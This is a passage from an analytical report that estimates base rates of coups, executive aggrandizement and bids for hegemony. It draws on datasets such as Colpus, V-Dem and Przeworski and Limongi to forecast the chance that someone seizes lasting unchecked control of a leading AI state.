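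Using the Colpus data, Chin and colleagues found that poverty predicts regime change coups but not leader reshuffling coups. If a forecaster discards the reshuffling coups because they leave the system much as it was, the frequency of the remaining coups depends more on poverty. The average for all states is then an even worse guide to the risk in a rich one.

### Answer to the standard question

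A coup counts towards the standard question only if it puts somebody in unchecked control for at least ten years. VOA names 96 African leaders whom coups removed between 1952 and 2014, long enough ago to see whether their successors lasted a decade. About 30 of the successors did, including Mobutu in Congo and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. Most of these 30 or so replaced rulers who also faced few checks. Fewer than ten of them overthrew an elected government, among them Omar al-Bashir in Sudan and Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia.

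Depending on whether coups against autocrats count, then, somewhere between a tenth and three-tenths of successful coups qualify. Applying the African shares to the whole world gives these results:

| Rate of successful coups | One-tenth qualify | Three-tenths qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1950 (2.0% a year) | 6% | 17% |
| Since 2003 (0.7% a year) | 2% | 6% |

The one-tenth column is somewhat too low for a democracy, because the denominator includes many years in which a country had no elected government to overthrow. The three-tenths column is too high for almost any state, because it counts every long-lived dictator who replaced another. A reasonable single estimate from this class is about 6%, with a range of 2% to 17%. Including self-coups would raise this to about 7% if leaders who seized extra power kept it as often as successful plotters did.

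## Estimate from coups in rich democracies

The 6% estimate comes mostly from coups in poor states, many of which had no elected government to overthrow. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson, 2016) notes that only about a quarter of successful coups since 1950 removed democratically elected governments. A forecaster estimating the risk in the United States could discard the other three-quarters, then the coups in poor democracies. This lowers the estimate to about 1%, but so few cases remain that the result depends on how the forecaster treats a count of zero.

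### Income and the risk of a coup

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Because coups might cause poverty as well as result from it, they allowed for effects in both directions. They found that poverty made coups much more likely, but found little sign that coups slowed income growth. They also found that one coup made further coups more likely. Coups in their sample were 21 times more common among the poorest countries than among the richest, as Przeworski and Limongi noted in *Modernization* (1997). The Globalist, apparently describing the same study, reported that each doubling of income per head cut the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region.

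Przeworski and Limongi studied what ends democracies, counting those ended by elected leaders as well as by soldiers. They classified 224 regimes in 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, and compared each democracy's survival with its income per person the year before, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. Democracies with incomes up to $1,000 per person had a 12.5% chance of ending in any given year. Between $2,001 and $3,000, the chance was 3.8%. Above $7,000, no democracy ended in a combined 619 years of observation, even though 107 of those years followed a year without economic growth. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, with an income of $6,055 in 1975, the year before its generals took power.

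One possible explanation is that fighting for dictatorship is less worthwhile in a rich country. The winner gets all of the national income, but the fight destroys part of the economy. People who are already well off gain less from taking everything, and a rich economy takes longer to recover from the damage. Przeworski and Limongi thought this explanation plausible but hard to prove.

In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used data up to about 2018 to test how a country's income relates to its risk of a coup and, separately, of a takeover by elected leaders. He used survival models, which estimate how a country's characteristics raise or lower its risk, or hazard, of each event. With the Polity dataset, which scores how democratic countries' institutions are, his coefficients imply that doubling a country's income reduces the hazard of a coup by about 42% and the hazard of a takeover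 by elected leaders by about 33%. With ratings from the organisation Freedom House, both effects had the same direction but were not statistically significant.

Some researchers doubt that wealth itself protects democracies. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that earlier studies left out historical factors that made some countries both rich and democratic. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income also predicted democracy poorly in Latin America between 1945 and 1996, although Treisman traced the anomaly in similar data to Argentina and Uruguay. A forecaster can use income to define the class without settling this dispute, provided that the target state shares the history of the other rich democracies. But if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, becoming richer through AI would not make a state safer.

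### Counting breakdowns above an income cut-off

Przeworski and Limongi's figures show how the estimate falls as the class narrows:

| Minimum income (1985 dollars) | Democracy-years | Breakdowns | Annual rate | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,611 | 39 | 2.4% | 52% |
| $4,000 | 960 | 4 | 0.42% | 12% |
| $5,000 | 853 | 2 | 0.23% | 7% |
| $6,000 | 740 | 1 | 0.14% | 4% |
| $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

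Nearly all of the reduction comes from income, and being a democracy does not seem to lower the rate much on its own. The rate in the first row is slightly higher than the 2% rate of successful coups in all states, though it also includes takeovers by elected leaders.

Three of the four breakdowns above $4,000 took place in Argentina and the other in Uruguay, so they are closer to two independent pieces of evidence than to four. Only Uruguay's dictatorship, which ran from 1973 to 1985, would count towards the standard question, because none of Argentina's lasted ten years. If only dictatorships that lasted ten years are counted, the rate above $4,000 is one in 960 per year, or 3% over 30 years, and the rate above $5,000 is zero.

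The estimate is sensitive to the income cut-off. Raising it from $6,000 to $6,055 removes the only remaining breakdown, Argentina's, and leaves 736 democracy-years with none. A cut-off set just above the richest democracy to fail will always exclude every failure, whatever the true risk. A democracy has also since failed at a higher income. Argentina's $6,055 is equivalent to only about $12,700 in the 2011 prices that Treisman used, and he found that, foreign occupations aside, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000. The highest case was Hungary in 2018, under an elected leader who had gradually weakened the checks on his power.

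### Borderline cases

France in 1958 is the hardest case to classify. In May, French officers and settlers seized power in Algiers, and paratroopers then took Corsica. Under threat of a landing in Paris, parliament made Charles de Gaulle prime minister, with emergency powers and authority to draft a new constitution. In the Polity dataset, this counts as the end of a democracy. Przeworski and Limongi recorded no French breakdown, and Treisman left the case out because it was not clearly a coup, a civil war, an invasion or a takeover by a sitting leader. De Gaulle stayed in office for more than ten years, which meets the standard question's test of lasting control, but his control was not unchecked, because he faced elections throughout and resigned in 1969 after losing a referendum.

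In April 1961 a group of generals seized Algiers again, this time to stop de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the conscripts by radio, many of them refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

The 1967 coup in Greece overthrew a democracy, but the country's income was $3,176, well below every cut-off in the table. A forecaster who defined the class by NATO membership instead of income would have to include the coup. It would still not meet the ten-year requirement, because the colonels lost power after seven years.

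Spain was clearly rich enough, with an income per person of $7,390 by 1976. In February 1981 Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 members of the Civil Guard attempted a coup, but gave up soon after King Juan Carlos denounced them. Meyersson thinks the plotters may have misjudged the king's support, and repeats a story that one of them said afterwards, "The next time, cut the King's phone line!" In Chile in 1973, Augusto Pinochet's side had reportedly cut a loyal admiral's phone line. If details like this decide whether a coup succeeds, the failure of Spain's coup is only weak evidence that rich democracies are safe.

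In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Just after 1 am, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end it, including 18 from Yoon's party. He backed down at about 4:30 am. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus data, wrote in Asia Times that this was a failed self-coup, and that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed. The Constitutional Court upheld Yoon's impeachment in April 2025, but GIGA, a German research institute, warned that partisan networks in the security services could still erode South Korean democracy. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that democracy there barely survived the night.

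The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) describes how the center came to classify the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted dissident coup and an attempted self-coup. Two days after the attack, the center was not yet sure that the attackers had organised in advance or wanted to change who controlled the government. By the end of January it had enough evidence for the first label. It added the second after further evidence emerged of President Trump's part in trying to displace the authority of Congress.

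Chin and Wright also list Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election as a self-coup attempt. Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude the Capitol attack, because nobody was trying to unseat the sitting president. In early 2021, KTVZ reported that the Cline Center's only other American entry was a 1948 conspiracy by Communist Party members, and that the center was considering adding white supremacists' 1996 murder of an Arkansas family.

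None of these attempts in France, Spain, South Korea or the United States gave anyone lasting, unchecked control. The count in rich democracies for the standard question is therefore zero, unless a forecaster includes France in 1958 despite the objections.

### Estimating from zero events

Having no coups in 2,000 country-years shows that the risk is small, but not that it is zero. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a probability from a count of zero.

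The rule of three gives an upper bound. If the annual hazard is h, the chance of seeing no events in N country-years is (1 − h)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for h gives approximately

h = 3/N.

If the hazard were any higher, the chance of seeing so few coups would be less than 5%. The result is an upper bound, so a forecaster who reports it as a best guess will usually overestimate the risk.

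Laplace's rule of succession does give a best guess. It starts by treating every possible hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After s events in N country-years the estimate is

(s + 1)/(N + 2),

which is the frequency one would get after adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a coup and one without. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more initial weight to hazards near 0 and 1. It amounts to adding half a coup and half a year without one:

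(s + 0.5)/(N + 1).

With zero events in 2,000 country-years, the upper bound on the annual hazard is 0.15%, Laplace's estimate is 0.05% and the Jeffreys estimate is 0.025%. Over 30 years these become about 4.4%, 1.5% and 0.75%.

The real record is almost as long. Przeworski and Limongi's 736 democracy-years above $6,055 came from 32 democracies and ended in 1990. If all 32 stayed rich and democratic through the end of 2025, they would add 1,120 country-years, for a total of about 1,850. Some may have dropped out of the class, so the total is approximate. None of the 32 has had a successful coup since 1990. The later years provide a fairer test than the earlier ones because Przeworski and Limongi could not have chosen their income threshold to exclude failures that had not yet happened.

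The table gives the 30-year chance under each rule. The last column shows the result if a forecaster counts France in 1958 as a successful seizure in a rich democracy.

| Rule | 0 in 736 | 0 in 1,850 | 1 in 1,850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Laplace's rule | 4.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 95% upper bound | 11.5% | 4.8% | 7.4% |

Counting one disputed case triples the Jeffreys estimate and doubles Laplace's. Adding 35 years of observations from 32 countries only reduces the estimates by a factor of about 2.5. The choice of rule changes the result more than either, since the upper bound is about six times the Jeffreys estimate from the same 1,850 country-years.

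These rules also don't account for what the event is. The record for rich democracies contains no successful coups, no coups that led to ten years of dictatorship and no restorations of absolute monarchy. Laplace's rule gives each of these a 1.6% chance over 30 years, although the second must be rarer than the first and the third is surely rarer still.

Failed attempts add information that the count of zero successful coups leaves out. If the class includes the French generals' revolt of 1961, the Spanish coup attempt of 1981, the 2021 Capitol attack and Yoon's 2024 declaration of martial law, it has four attempts in 1,850 country-years, or 0.22% a year. If such attempts succeeded half the time, as coup attempts do worldwide, the chance of a successful one within 30 years would be 3.2%. Laplace's rule, applied to no successes in four attempts, gives a success rate of one in six and a 30-year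 chance of 1.1%. Both results are probably somewhat low, because a thorough search would find other attempts.

Treisman's survival models need no cut-off because they use all democracies and estimate the risk for a country with the income, growth and political history of the United States. The models have some predictive value. Versions fitted to data up to 2017 ranked eight of the 11 democracies that failed in 2019 and 2020, by one set of ratings, among the 20 most at risk in their categories. But the estimate for the United States varies enormously with the definition of failure. The annual hazard is 0.6% for losing Freedom House's "free" rating, 0.04% for falling below Polity's threshold for democracy, and 0.00002% for ceasing to be an electoral democracy in a third dataset. Over 30 years, the risks are 17%, 1.2% and 0.0006%. A country can lose its "free" rating without becoming a dictatorship,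 which explains part of the gap, but the record can't justify enough confidence in a statistical model to rely on the smallest figure.

### Narrow classes and small samples

Rich democracies resemble the United States much more than Niger does, so their record is more relevant, but it gives a far less precise estimate. Random variation makes the rate for all states uncertain by only about 13%. With the four breakdowns above $4,000, the true rate could be from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed rate, even if the four were independent.

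Narrowing the class to the United States' own history, the closest match available, raises the estimate. By 2018 the country had been a democracy for 218 years on Polity's definition. Laplace's rule gives a country with that record a 13% chance of losing its democracy within 30 years, eight times the estimate from rich democracies. The figure is higher because it is based on fewer years of observation, not because the country is in more danger. A narrow class with no events therefore tends to give too high an estimate, but broadening the class is misleading when most of its members face different risks from the target.

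A forecaster could also define the class by a democracy's age instead of its income. Treisman found that no democracy had failed after more than 52 years, again leaving out foreign occupations. Defining the class by age would include old democracies that are still poor and exclude rich but younger ones such as South Korea. The United States qualifies either way, but a forecaster who tries several definitions and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate will underestimate the risk.

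China doesn't belong in the class under any of these definitions. Its growing wealth is also less reassuring than a democracy's, because income may matter less in autocracies. According to *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, a recession raises the probability of a coup attempt in an autocracy by 47%, but income level has only a weak effect.

Survivorship bias probably makes rich democracies look safer than they are. Meyersson found that a successful coup in a democracy lowers growth by up to 1.3% a year for a decade, so coups leave some countries too poor to be included in the class. Conditions may also change within 30 years, particularly if governments use AI to replace soldiers like those who refused to follow the French generals in 1961.

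### Answer to the standard question

For a leading AI state that is also a rich democracy, this class gives an estimate of about 1%, with a range of 0.2% to 5%. The top of the range is the upper bound from zero events in 1,850 country-years. The bottom is a quarter of the Jeffreys estimate of 0.8%, on the assumption that only a quarter of successful seizures would last ten years. One of the four successful seizures in Argentina and Uruguay lasted that long.

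The central figure is lower than Laplace's 1.6% because some seizures would not last. It is higher than a quarter of 1.6% because that fraction is based on only four cases, and because neighbouring years in the same country are not independent, so 1,850 country-years provide less evidence than 1,850 independent observations would. The estimate covers coups and sudden self-coups, but not elected leaders who gradually remove checks on their power, as in Hungary, the richest democracy to fail in Treisman's data.

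## Estimate from elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power

Hungary's democracy ended without a coup, so it does not count towards the 1% estimate for rich democracies. The estimate for a rich democracy is about 3% if the reference class is instead elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power, such as Viktor Orbán, who took office in Hungary in 2010. However, most of these leaders end up with much less power than the standard question requires.

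### Executive aggrandizement

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) called this process executive aggrandizement. An elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time, usually by legal means. For example, the leader might fill the constitutional court with allies, then take over the electoral commission, then make it harder for critical newspapers to operate. Bermeo found that since the Cold War, open-ended coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common, while executive aggrandizement and subtler election manipulation had become more common. The newer methods are hard to oppose because parliaments, courts and elections give them legitimacy.

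Coup datasets miss executive aggrandizement because the takeover doesn't happen on a single day and, as in a self-coup, the leader already holds office. Presidents Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled Venezuela's democracy while in office, but someone looking only at coup data would conclude that nobody manages to seize power there, because all 13 recorded coup attempts failed.

Elected leaders are now the main cause of democratic decline. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) found that such leaders were responsible for 33 of the 47 declines in democracies since 1994, according to the University of Gothenburg's *More and more democracies are creeping towards dictatorships*.

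### How V-Dem identifies an autocratization episode

The most detailed data on gradual takeovers come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings of elections, voting rights, free expression and freedom of association. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues used V-Dem's data to find 680 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a country became substantially more or less democratic. They call the declines autocratization episodes.

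Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, set out rules for identifying an episode of democratic decline. A possible episode begins when a country's score on a democracy index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2020 and then 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69 in the next four years. By 2023 the total fall is 0.08, which is too small to count. In 2024 it reaches 0.11, so the decline is recorded as an episode that began in 2021.

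The episode is over if five years pass without another fall of 0.01, if the index rises by 0.03 in one year, or if it rises by 0.10 over five years. Researchers then date its end to the last year with a fall of at least 0.01.

A democracy breaks down if it becomes a closed autocracy, which has no multiparty elections for the head of government. It also breaks down if it becomes an electoral autocracy and either holds an election while it is one or remains one for five years. In an electoral autocracy, several parties compete, but the elections are not free and fair or the government restricts speech and association too heavily.

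Because the rules are retrospective, researchers often recognise an episode long after it began. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) added ten episodes to V-Dem's list, including one in Cambodia that it traced back to 2015. The latest count therefore tends to understate how many countries are in decline.

### Onset and breakdown rates

Boese and colleagues counted 2,188 country-years from 1993 to 2019 in which a democracy was not already in an episode. An episode began in 59 of them, a rate of 2.7% a year, compared with 1.7% from 1900 to 1992.

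Most democracies that enter an episode do not survive it. Of the 59 episodes that began after 1992, 47 had ended by 2019, and 36 of those (77%) ended in breakdown. The share was almost the same before 1993. Multiplying the two rates gives the annual chance that a democracy enters an episode which ends in breakdown:

2.7% × 77% = 2.1%.

Over 30 years this comes to 47%, close to the 46% chance that an average country has a successful coup. Coups cause some of the breakdowns, so the two figures partly count the same events.

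Newer data give different breakdown rates. In a January 2025 policy brief, the V-Dem Institute counted 41 breakdowns in the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome, or 84%. Nord and colleagues found a lower share in the 2026 report, where 15 of the 28 democracies with an episode still under way had broken down. But eight of the other 13 were added to the list only in the past two years, so more may still break down. Using 84% instead of 77% raises the 30-year figure only from 47% to 50%.

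Many of these breakdowns are brief. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts an episode of autocratization as reversed if the country began to recover within five years of its end. By that measure, countries reversed 48% of all finished episodes since 1900 and 70% of those since the mid-1990s. Most of the democracies that recovered had broken down first. Zambia, for example, had become an electoral autocracy under President Edgar Lungu before voters removed him in 2021.

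Those percentages include countries that were already autocracies when they declined. The V-Dem Institute estimated that 54% of democracies that broke down in the past 30 years recovered. Recovery usually starts early. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its previous level of democracy after an episode that lasted more than a decade. The 46% that did not recover are therefore a reasonable proxy for takeovers that last ten years, although some broke down too recently to be sure.

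### Venezuela and Hungary

Even when scholars agree that a leader dismantled a democracy, they may disagree about when it happened. Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999 and replaced the constitution that year. In 2004 his allies enlarged the Supreme Court and filled the new seats. But in 2007 he lost a referendum that would have increased his powers, and he accepted the result, so voters could evidently still check him. He abolished term limits through another referendum in 2009. Maduro succeeded him when he died in 2013. The opposition won control of the legislature in 2015, but by the end of 2017 Maduro had used the Supreme Court and a new constituent assembly to take away the legislature's powers.

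A forecaster could reasonably date the seizure to 2004, 2009 or 2017. If it is dated to 2017, the leader who completed the seizure is not the one who dismantled most of the checks. Counting by leader would then give one failure and one success, while counting by country would give one success.

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Orbán took office in 2010, meaning that it had free and fair elections and that its courts and legislature effectively constrained the government. V-Dem dates the start of its decline to around that time, but classifies it as an electoral autocracy only from 2018. Whether Orbán's control counts as lasting depends on which date is used. He had 15 years of control by 2025 if the count starts in 2010, but would not reach ten years until 2028 if it starts in 2018.

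Orbán also probably never had unchecked control. In March 2026 Nord and colleagues still classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, and its democratic decline since 2009 was the largest of any episode under way. They also reported growing protests and an opposition organising for an election in April. A ruler with unchecked control would have no reason to worry about such an election. Hungary is a clear case of democratic breakdown by V-Dem's threshold, but it probably does not count towards the standard question.

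### Electoral autocracy and unchecked control

The outcome people fear from AI is much worse than a typical electoral autocracy. The V-Dem Institute attributes most recent democratic recoveries to some combination of courts, elections, opposition parties and mass protest. These checks depend on people whom a ruler with loyal AI systems might no longer need.

Some leaders also fail through their own mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) paired democracies that survived an attempted takeover by an elected leader with similar ones that did not. The leaders who failed used much the same tactics as those who succeeded, but made serious errors, including policy blunders that cost them their positions. The survival of these democracies is therefore only weak evidence that their institutions would have stopped a more competent leader.

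We can estimate how often breakdown leads to unchecked control from the worst cases in the 2026 report. Among the 20 countries it describes in most detail, elected leaders turned eight democracies into electoral autocracies: Hungary, Serbia, India, Mexico, Georgia, Indonesia, El Salvador and Nicaragua. It seems clear only in El Salvador and Nicaragua that no institution could now lawfully remove the ruler. Nayib Bukele's party replaced El Salvador's senior judges and abolished presidential term limits. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega shut down or silenced the opposition and adopted a new constitution in 2025.

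Two out of eight is probably too low, because a list of current episodes leaves out leaders who have already finished dismantling the checks on their power. Nord and colleagues note that the episodes in Russia and Türkiye ended because autocracy had become stable. Adding Russia, Türkiye and Venezuela, and counting Russia and Venezuela as unchecked, gives four out of 11. One-third is a reasonable middle value, although someone who judged India or Türkiye differently could easily defend a higher one.

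### Onset and breakdown in rich democracies

High income protects democracies less in this class than it does against coups. Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to enter an episode, though the evidence was statistically weak. Once an episode began, income made no detectable difference to whether the democracy survived. Strong courts and a long history of democracy helped at both stages, while democratic neighbours seemed to help only at the second.

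None of these studies reports separate rates for rich democracies, but V-Dem's region of Western Europe and North America is a rough substitute. Its roughly 22 countries are all still democracies, and they have entered at least five episodes since 1994, one each in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom and two in the United States. Five onsets in about 700 country-years is 0.7% a year, roughly a quarter of the rate for all democracies.

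This rate depends heavily on the period chosen. All five episodes began in 2016 or later, and counting only the years since then gives 2.3% a year, nearly as high as the worldwide rate. The longer period seems safer because starting the count at the first onset biases the rate upward. But if conditions in rich democracies have changed permanently, the rate from the longer period is too low.

The table applies each step in turn. It assumes that elected leaders cause 70% of breakdowns worldwide, based on Lührmann and Lindberg's 33 out of 47. That share may be somewhat too high, because coups cause fewer declines, but those declines usually end democracy. The table doesn't apply the 70% share to Western countries, where none of the five episodes began with a coup.

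| Step | Share of cases that continue | All democracies, within 30 years | Western Europe and North America, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The democracy enters an episode | – | 56% | 19% |
| It breaks down | 77% | 47% | 15% |
| An elected leader is responsible | 70% worldwide, 100% in the West | 35% | 15% |
| Democracy does not return | 46% | 18% | 7% |
| The ruler's control is unchecked | One-third | 6% | 2.5% |

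The 15% chance of breakdown in the Western column is based on the worldwide breakdown share, which may be too high for these countries. The region has had no breakdowns since 1994, and Laplace's rule applied to zero breakdowns in 700 country-years gives 4% over 30 years. Replacing the 15% with 4% lowers the final estimate to 0.6%. However, four of the five episodes have not ended, so the zero count partly reflects how recently they began.

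For the United States, the figure could be much higher than 2.5%. Boese and colleagues dated its first episode to 2016, and the V-Dem Institute later cited the country as having avoided breakdown. Nord and colleagues have since found a second and much faster decline, which they attribute to President Trump's concentration of power in the presidency. Congress's score for constraining the president fell by a third in 2025. The country's score also fell on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers checks on the executive as well as elections. Only six one-year falls in any country since 2000 have been larger, five of which accompanied military coups and one a self-coup in Tunisia. American elections remained largely unaffected.

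If the United States is already in an episode, the first step in the table has happened. The remaining steps give

77% × 46% × 1/3 = 12%.

The breakdown share in this calculation comes mostly from younger democracies, and the United States has been a democracy much longer than nearly all of them. Its true risk is probably well below 12%, but there are too few old democracies with completed episodes to show how far below.

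### The dispute over measurement

V-Dem's scores depend on expert judgement, and experts may have become more pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng therefore used indicators that leave less room for opinion, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and how often journalists die in attacks. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the past decade.

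Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build V-Dem, responded with their own test in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They used observable facts about each country to predict the scores experts would give it. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less than some of the original ratings. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, agreed that democracy was declining or breaking down in at least some countries. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how widespread the problem is.

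This disagreement has little effect on the estimate. If all 11 episodes since 1993 that ended without a breakdown were imagined by experts, removing them would cut the number of onsets from 59 to 48. Every remaining completed episode would end in breakdown, however, so the annual risk of breakdown would rise only from 2.1% to 2.2%. Counting imaginary episodes makes onset look more common and breakdown after onset look less likely, and the two errors largely cancel out.

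Expert bias would matter more if experts also mistook democracies for autocracies, or if many of the unfinished episodes they identified weren't real. If expert pessimism explains the whole increase in onsets since 1992, the onset rate is 1.7% and the final figure for all democracies falls from 6% to 4%. For the West, discarding two of the five episodes lowers the final figure from 2.5% to 1.5%.

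Treisman's work moves the estimate much further. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he accepted that some backsliding had occurred but found that the global proportion of democracies was still close to its highest ever. In a comment on Little and Meng's work, he argued that low incomes and new institutions explain almost all of the decline. Many countries that became democracies after 1974 were poor, and their institutions had little time to become established. If he is right, the 6% estimate for all democracies is a poor guide to the risk in a rich, long-established one.

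The political science site Good Authority described a model in which the annual risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. No democracy had ever failed with an estimated risk that low. An annual risk of 1 in 3,000 amounts to a 1% chance over 30 years. If 46% of breakdowns last and one-third of those lead to unchecked control, the answer to the standard question is less than 0.2%.

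The same model's estimate for Weimar Germany gives some reason not to rely on so low a figure. It put the risk of democratic breakdown in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, at no more than 2.6%, even though that was 78 times its estimate for the United States. Models of this kind can identify countries where breakdown is more likely, but they may not account for whether a particular leader is already attacking the courts.

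Treisman's conclusion also applies only to democratic breakdown. In a talk summarised in Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he said that breakdown in the United States was extremely unlikely but that some erosion of democratic quality was quite plausible. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) disputes the more reassuring part, arguing that closer attention to history would have pointed to the risk of backsliding in the United States. The decline V-Dem recorded in 2025 fits both positions so far, since American democracy has eroded without breaking down.

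### Answer to the standard question

For a leading AI state that is also a rich democracy, this class gives an estimate of about 3%, with a range of 0.2% to 12%. The 3% is slightly above the 2.5% for Western Europe and North America because V-Dem already places the United States in an episode of democratic decline. The low end comes from the model that Good Authority described, and the high end applies the worldwide breakdown rate to a country whose decline has begun.

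The estimate covers only seizures by elected leaders, so it omits those by generals and company executives. It also includes some sudden self-coups that the previous class covers, so adding the two estimates would count those twice. The class does not apply to China, which has no competitive elections for its leader to undermine. For a democracy, the estimate is most sensitive to the share of lasting electoral autocracies in which the ruler escapes every check. That share rests on a judgement about 11 countries, and raising it from one-third to two-thirds would double the estimate.

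## Estimate from bids for hegemony and conquests by small groups

Generals and elected leaders who seize a state already hold office in it. A forecaster could instead look at cases where one society used an advantage in power to try to rule others. Scholars of international relations study states' attempts to dominate all their rivals, and some writers on AI cite the small bands of Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru. Every bid for hegemony in modern Europe failed, but most of the older systems studied ended up under one power. The Spanish conquests suggest that small groups can conquer much larger societies, although the expeditions that failed are much less famous. Neither record is about control of one's own government, so using either to answer the standard question requires a further assumption that is hard to defend.

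### Hegemonic bids in Europe

The usual list of European bids for hegemony has five entries. In the sixteenth century the Habsburg rulers Charles V and Philip II held Spain, the Low Countries and much of Italy, but they could not subdue France, the German Protestant princes or the Dutch rebels. Coalitions contained Louis XIV of France in a series of wars that ended in 1714. Napoleon had conquered or allied with most of the continent by 1807, but he lost an army in Russia in 1812 and his throne in 1814. Germany made the last two bids and lost both world wars to alliances that included Britain, Russia and the United States.

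The success rate is therefore zero in five. Prospect's *The 500 year war*, a review of the historian Brendan Simms's work, traces the struggle from Charles V through Napoleon to Hitler and Stalin. Adding Stalin makes the rate zero in six. Laplace's rule gives the next bid a 14% chance of success after five failures and 12.5% after six.

Changing how long dominance must last makes a bigger difference. Napoleon dominated most of the continent for about five years and Hitler for about four. Both fall short of the ten years the standard question requires, but a forecaster who dropped that requirement would count two successes in five.

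Political scientists usually explain the European failures with balance-of-power theory. When one state comes close to dominating a system, the others fear for their independence and combine against it. They may form alliances or build up their own strength, for example by copying the leader's weapons and institutions. If this always happened, hegemony would be rare everywhere.

Whether states balance against a leading power seems to depend on what kind of power it is. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reported that great powers systematically balanced against European land powers that approached hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that were comparably dominant in the wider world. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that, in the global maritime system, greater concentrations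 of power went with fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a dominant land power threatens to take its neighbours' territory.

Whether sea powers count as successful bids for hegemony depends on the definition. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have each had the leading navy at some point since 1500. All four succeeded if hegemony means naval and commercial primacy, but none did if it means ruling the other great powers. The United States did not rule them even during its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons. A state that led in AI and sold access to it abroad might resemble a sea power more than it resembled Napoleon's France, in which case other states might not unite against it.

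### Systems that did fall under one power

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and mostly tested it there. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies that test it on premodern and non-European systems. The book defines hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and classes a system as hierarchical if a single state dominated most of it politically and militarily. A stricter definition of hierarchy would have excluded almost every case, since even Rome had independent neighbours.

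The usual outcome in these studies was hegemony. Assyria came to dominate the ancient Middle East, the Maurya empire most of India, and Rome the Mediterranean. The state of Qin came to dominate the other kingdoms of ancient China, and China later dominated East Asia for most of the period from 1300 to 1900. In the Americas, the Aztecs and Incas built empires before the Spanish arrived. The clearest failure is Persia's attempt to conquer mainland Greece in the fifth century BCE.

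The eight studies cover seven systems, because two are about Rome. If Persia in Greece is the only failure, the success rate is six in seven, or 86%. The Aztecs are a doubtful success because hostile states such as Tlaxcala survived close to their capital. Counting the Aztecs as a failure lowers the rate to five in seven, or 71%.

Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why states fail to unite against a rising power. Resisting is expensive, and states that stay out also benefit if it works, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Some join the stronger side for a share of the gains. States may also be unsure which rival is most dangerous, especially when several want to dominate, and a coalition against the old leader can help a new one take its place. An aspiring hegemon can make it even harder for states to unite by bribing officials in rival states or offering separate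 deals to members of a coalition.

A threatened state also has trouble reforming itself, because copying the leading state's army or tax system takes power away from people inside the state, who resist. Better methods of administration let a conqueror hold more territory and use its resources for the next war. In Europe, by contrast, new powers kept joining the system from its edges. Russia and the United States were strong enough to help defeat a bid for hegemony that the older states might not have stopped alone.

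Other scholars have moved away from the idea that balance is normal. A review of four books, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concluded that the stronger versions of the theory were inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version might be consistent with it, but would not predict that balancing keeps a system balanced. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, go further, writing that every complex, hierarchical system has had periods in which one polity rose to power over the others. They count the United States as a hegemon, so their standard for hegemony is evidently looser than one that requires ruling other great powers.

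### Why the two records seem to conflict

The estimated success rate is 0% if a forecaster uses only modern Europe and 86% if they use the other seven systems. Much of this difference arises because the European figure counts bids, of which one system can have many, whereas the other figure counts whole systems.

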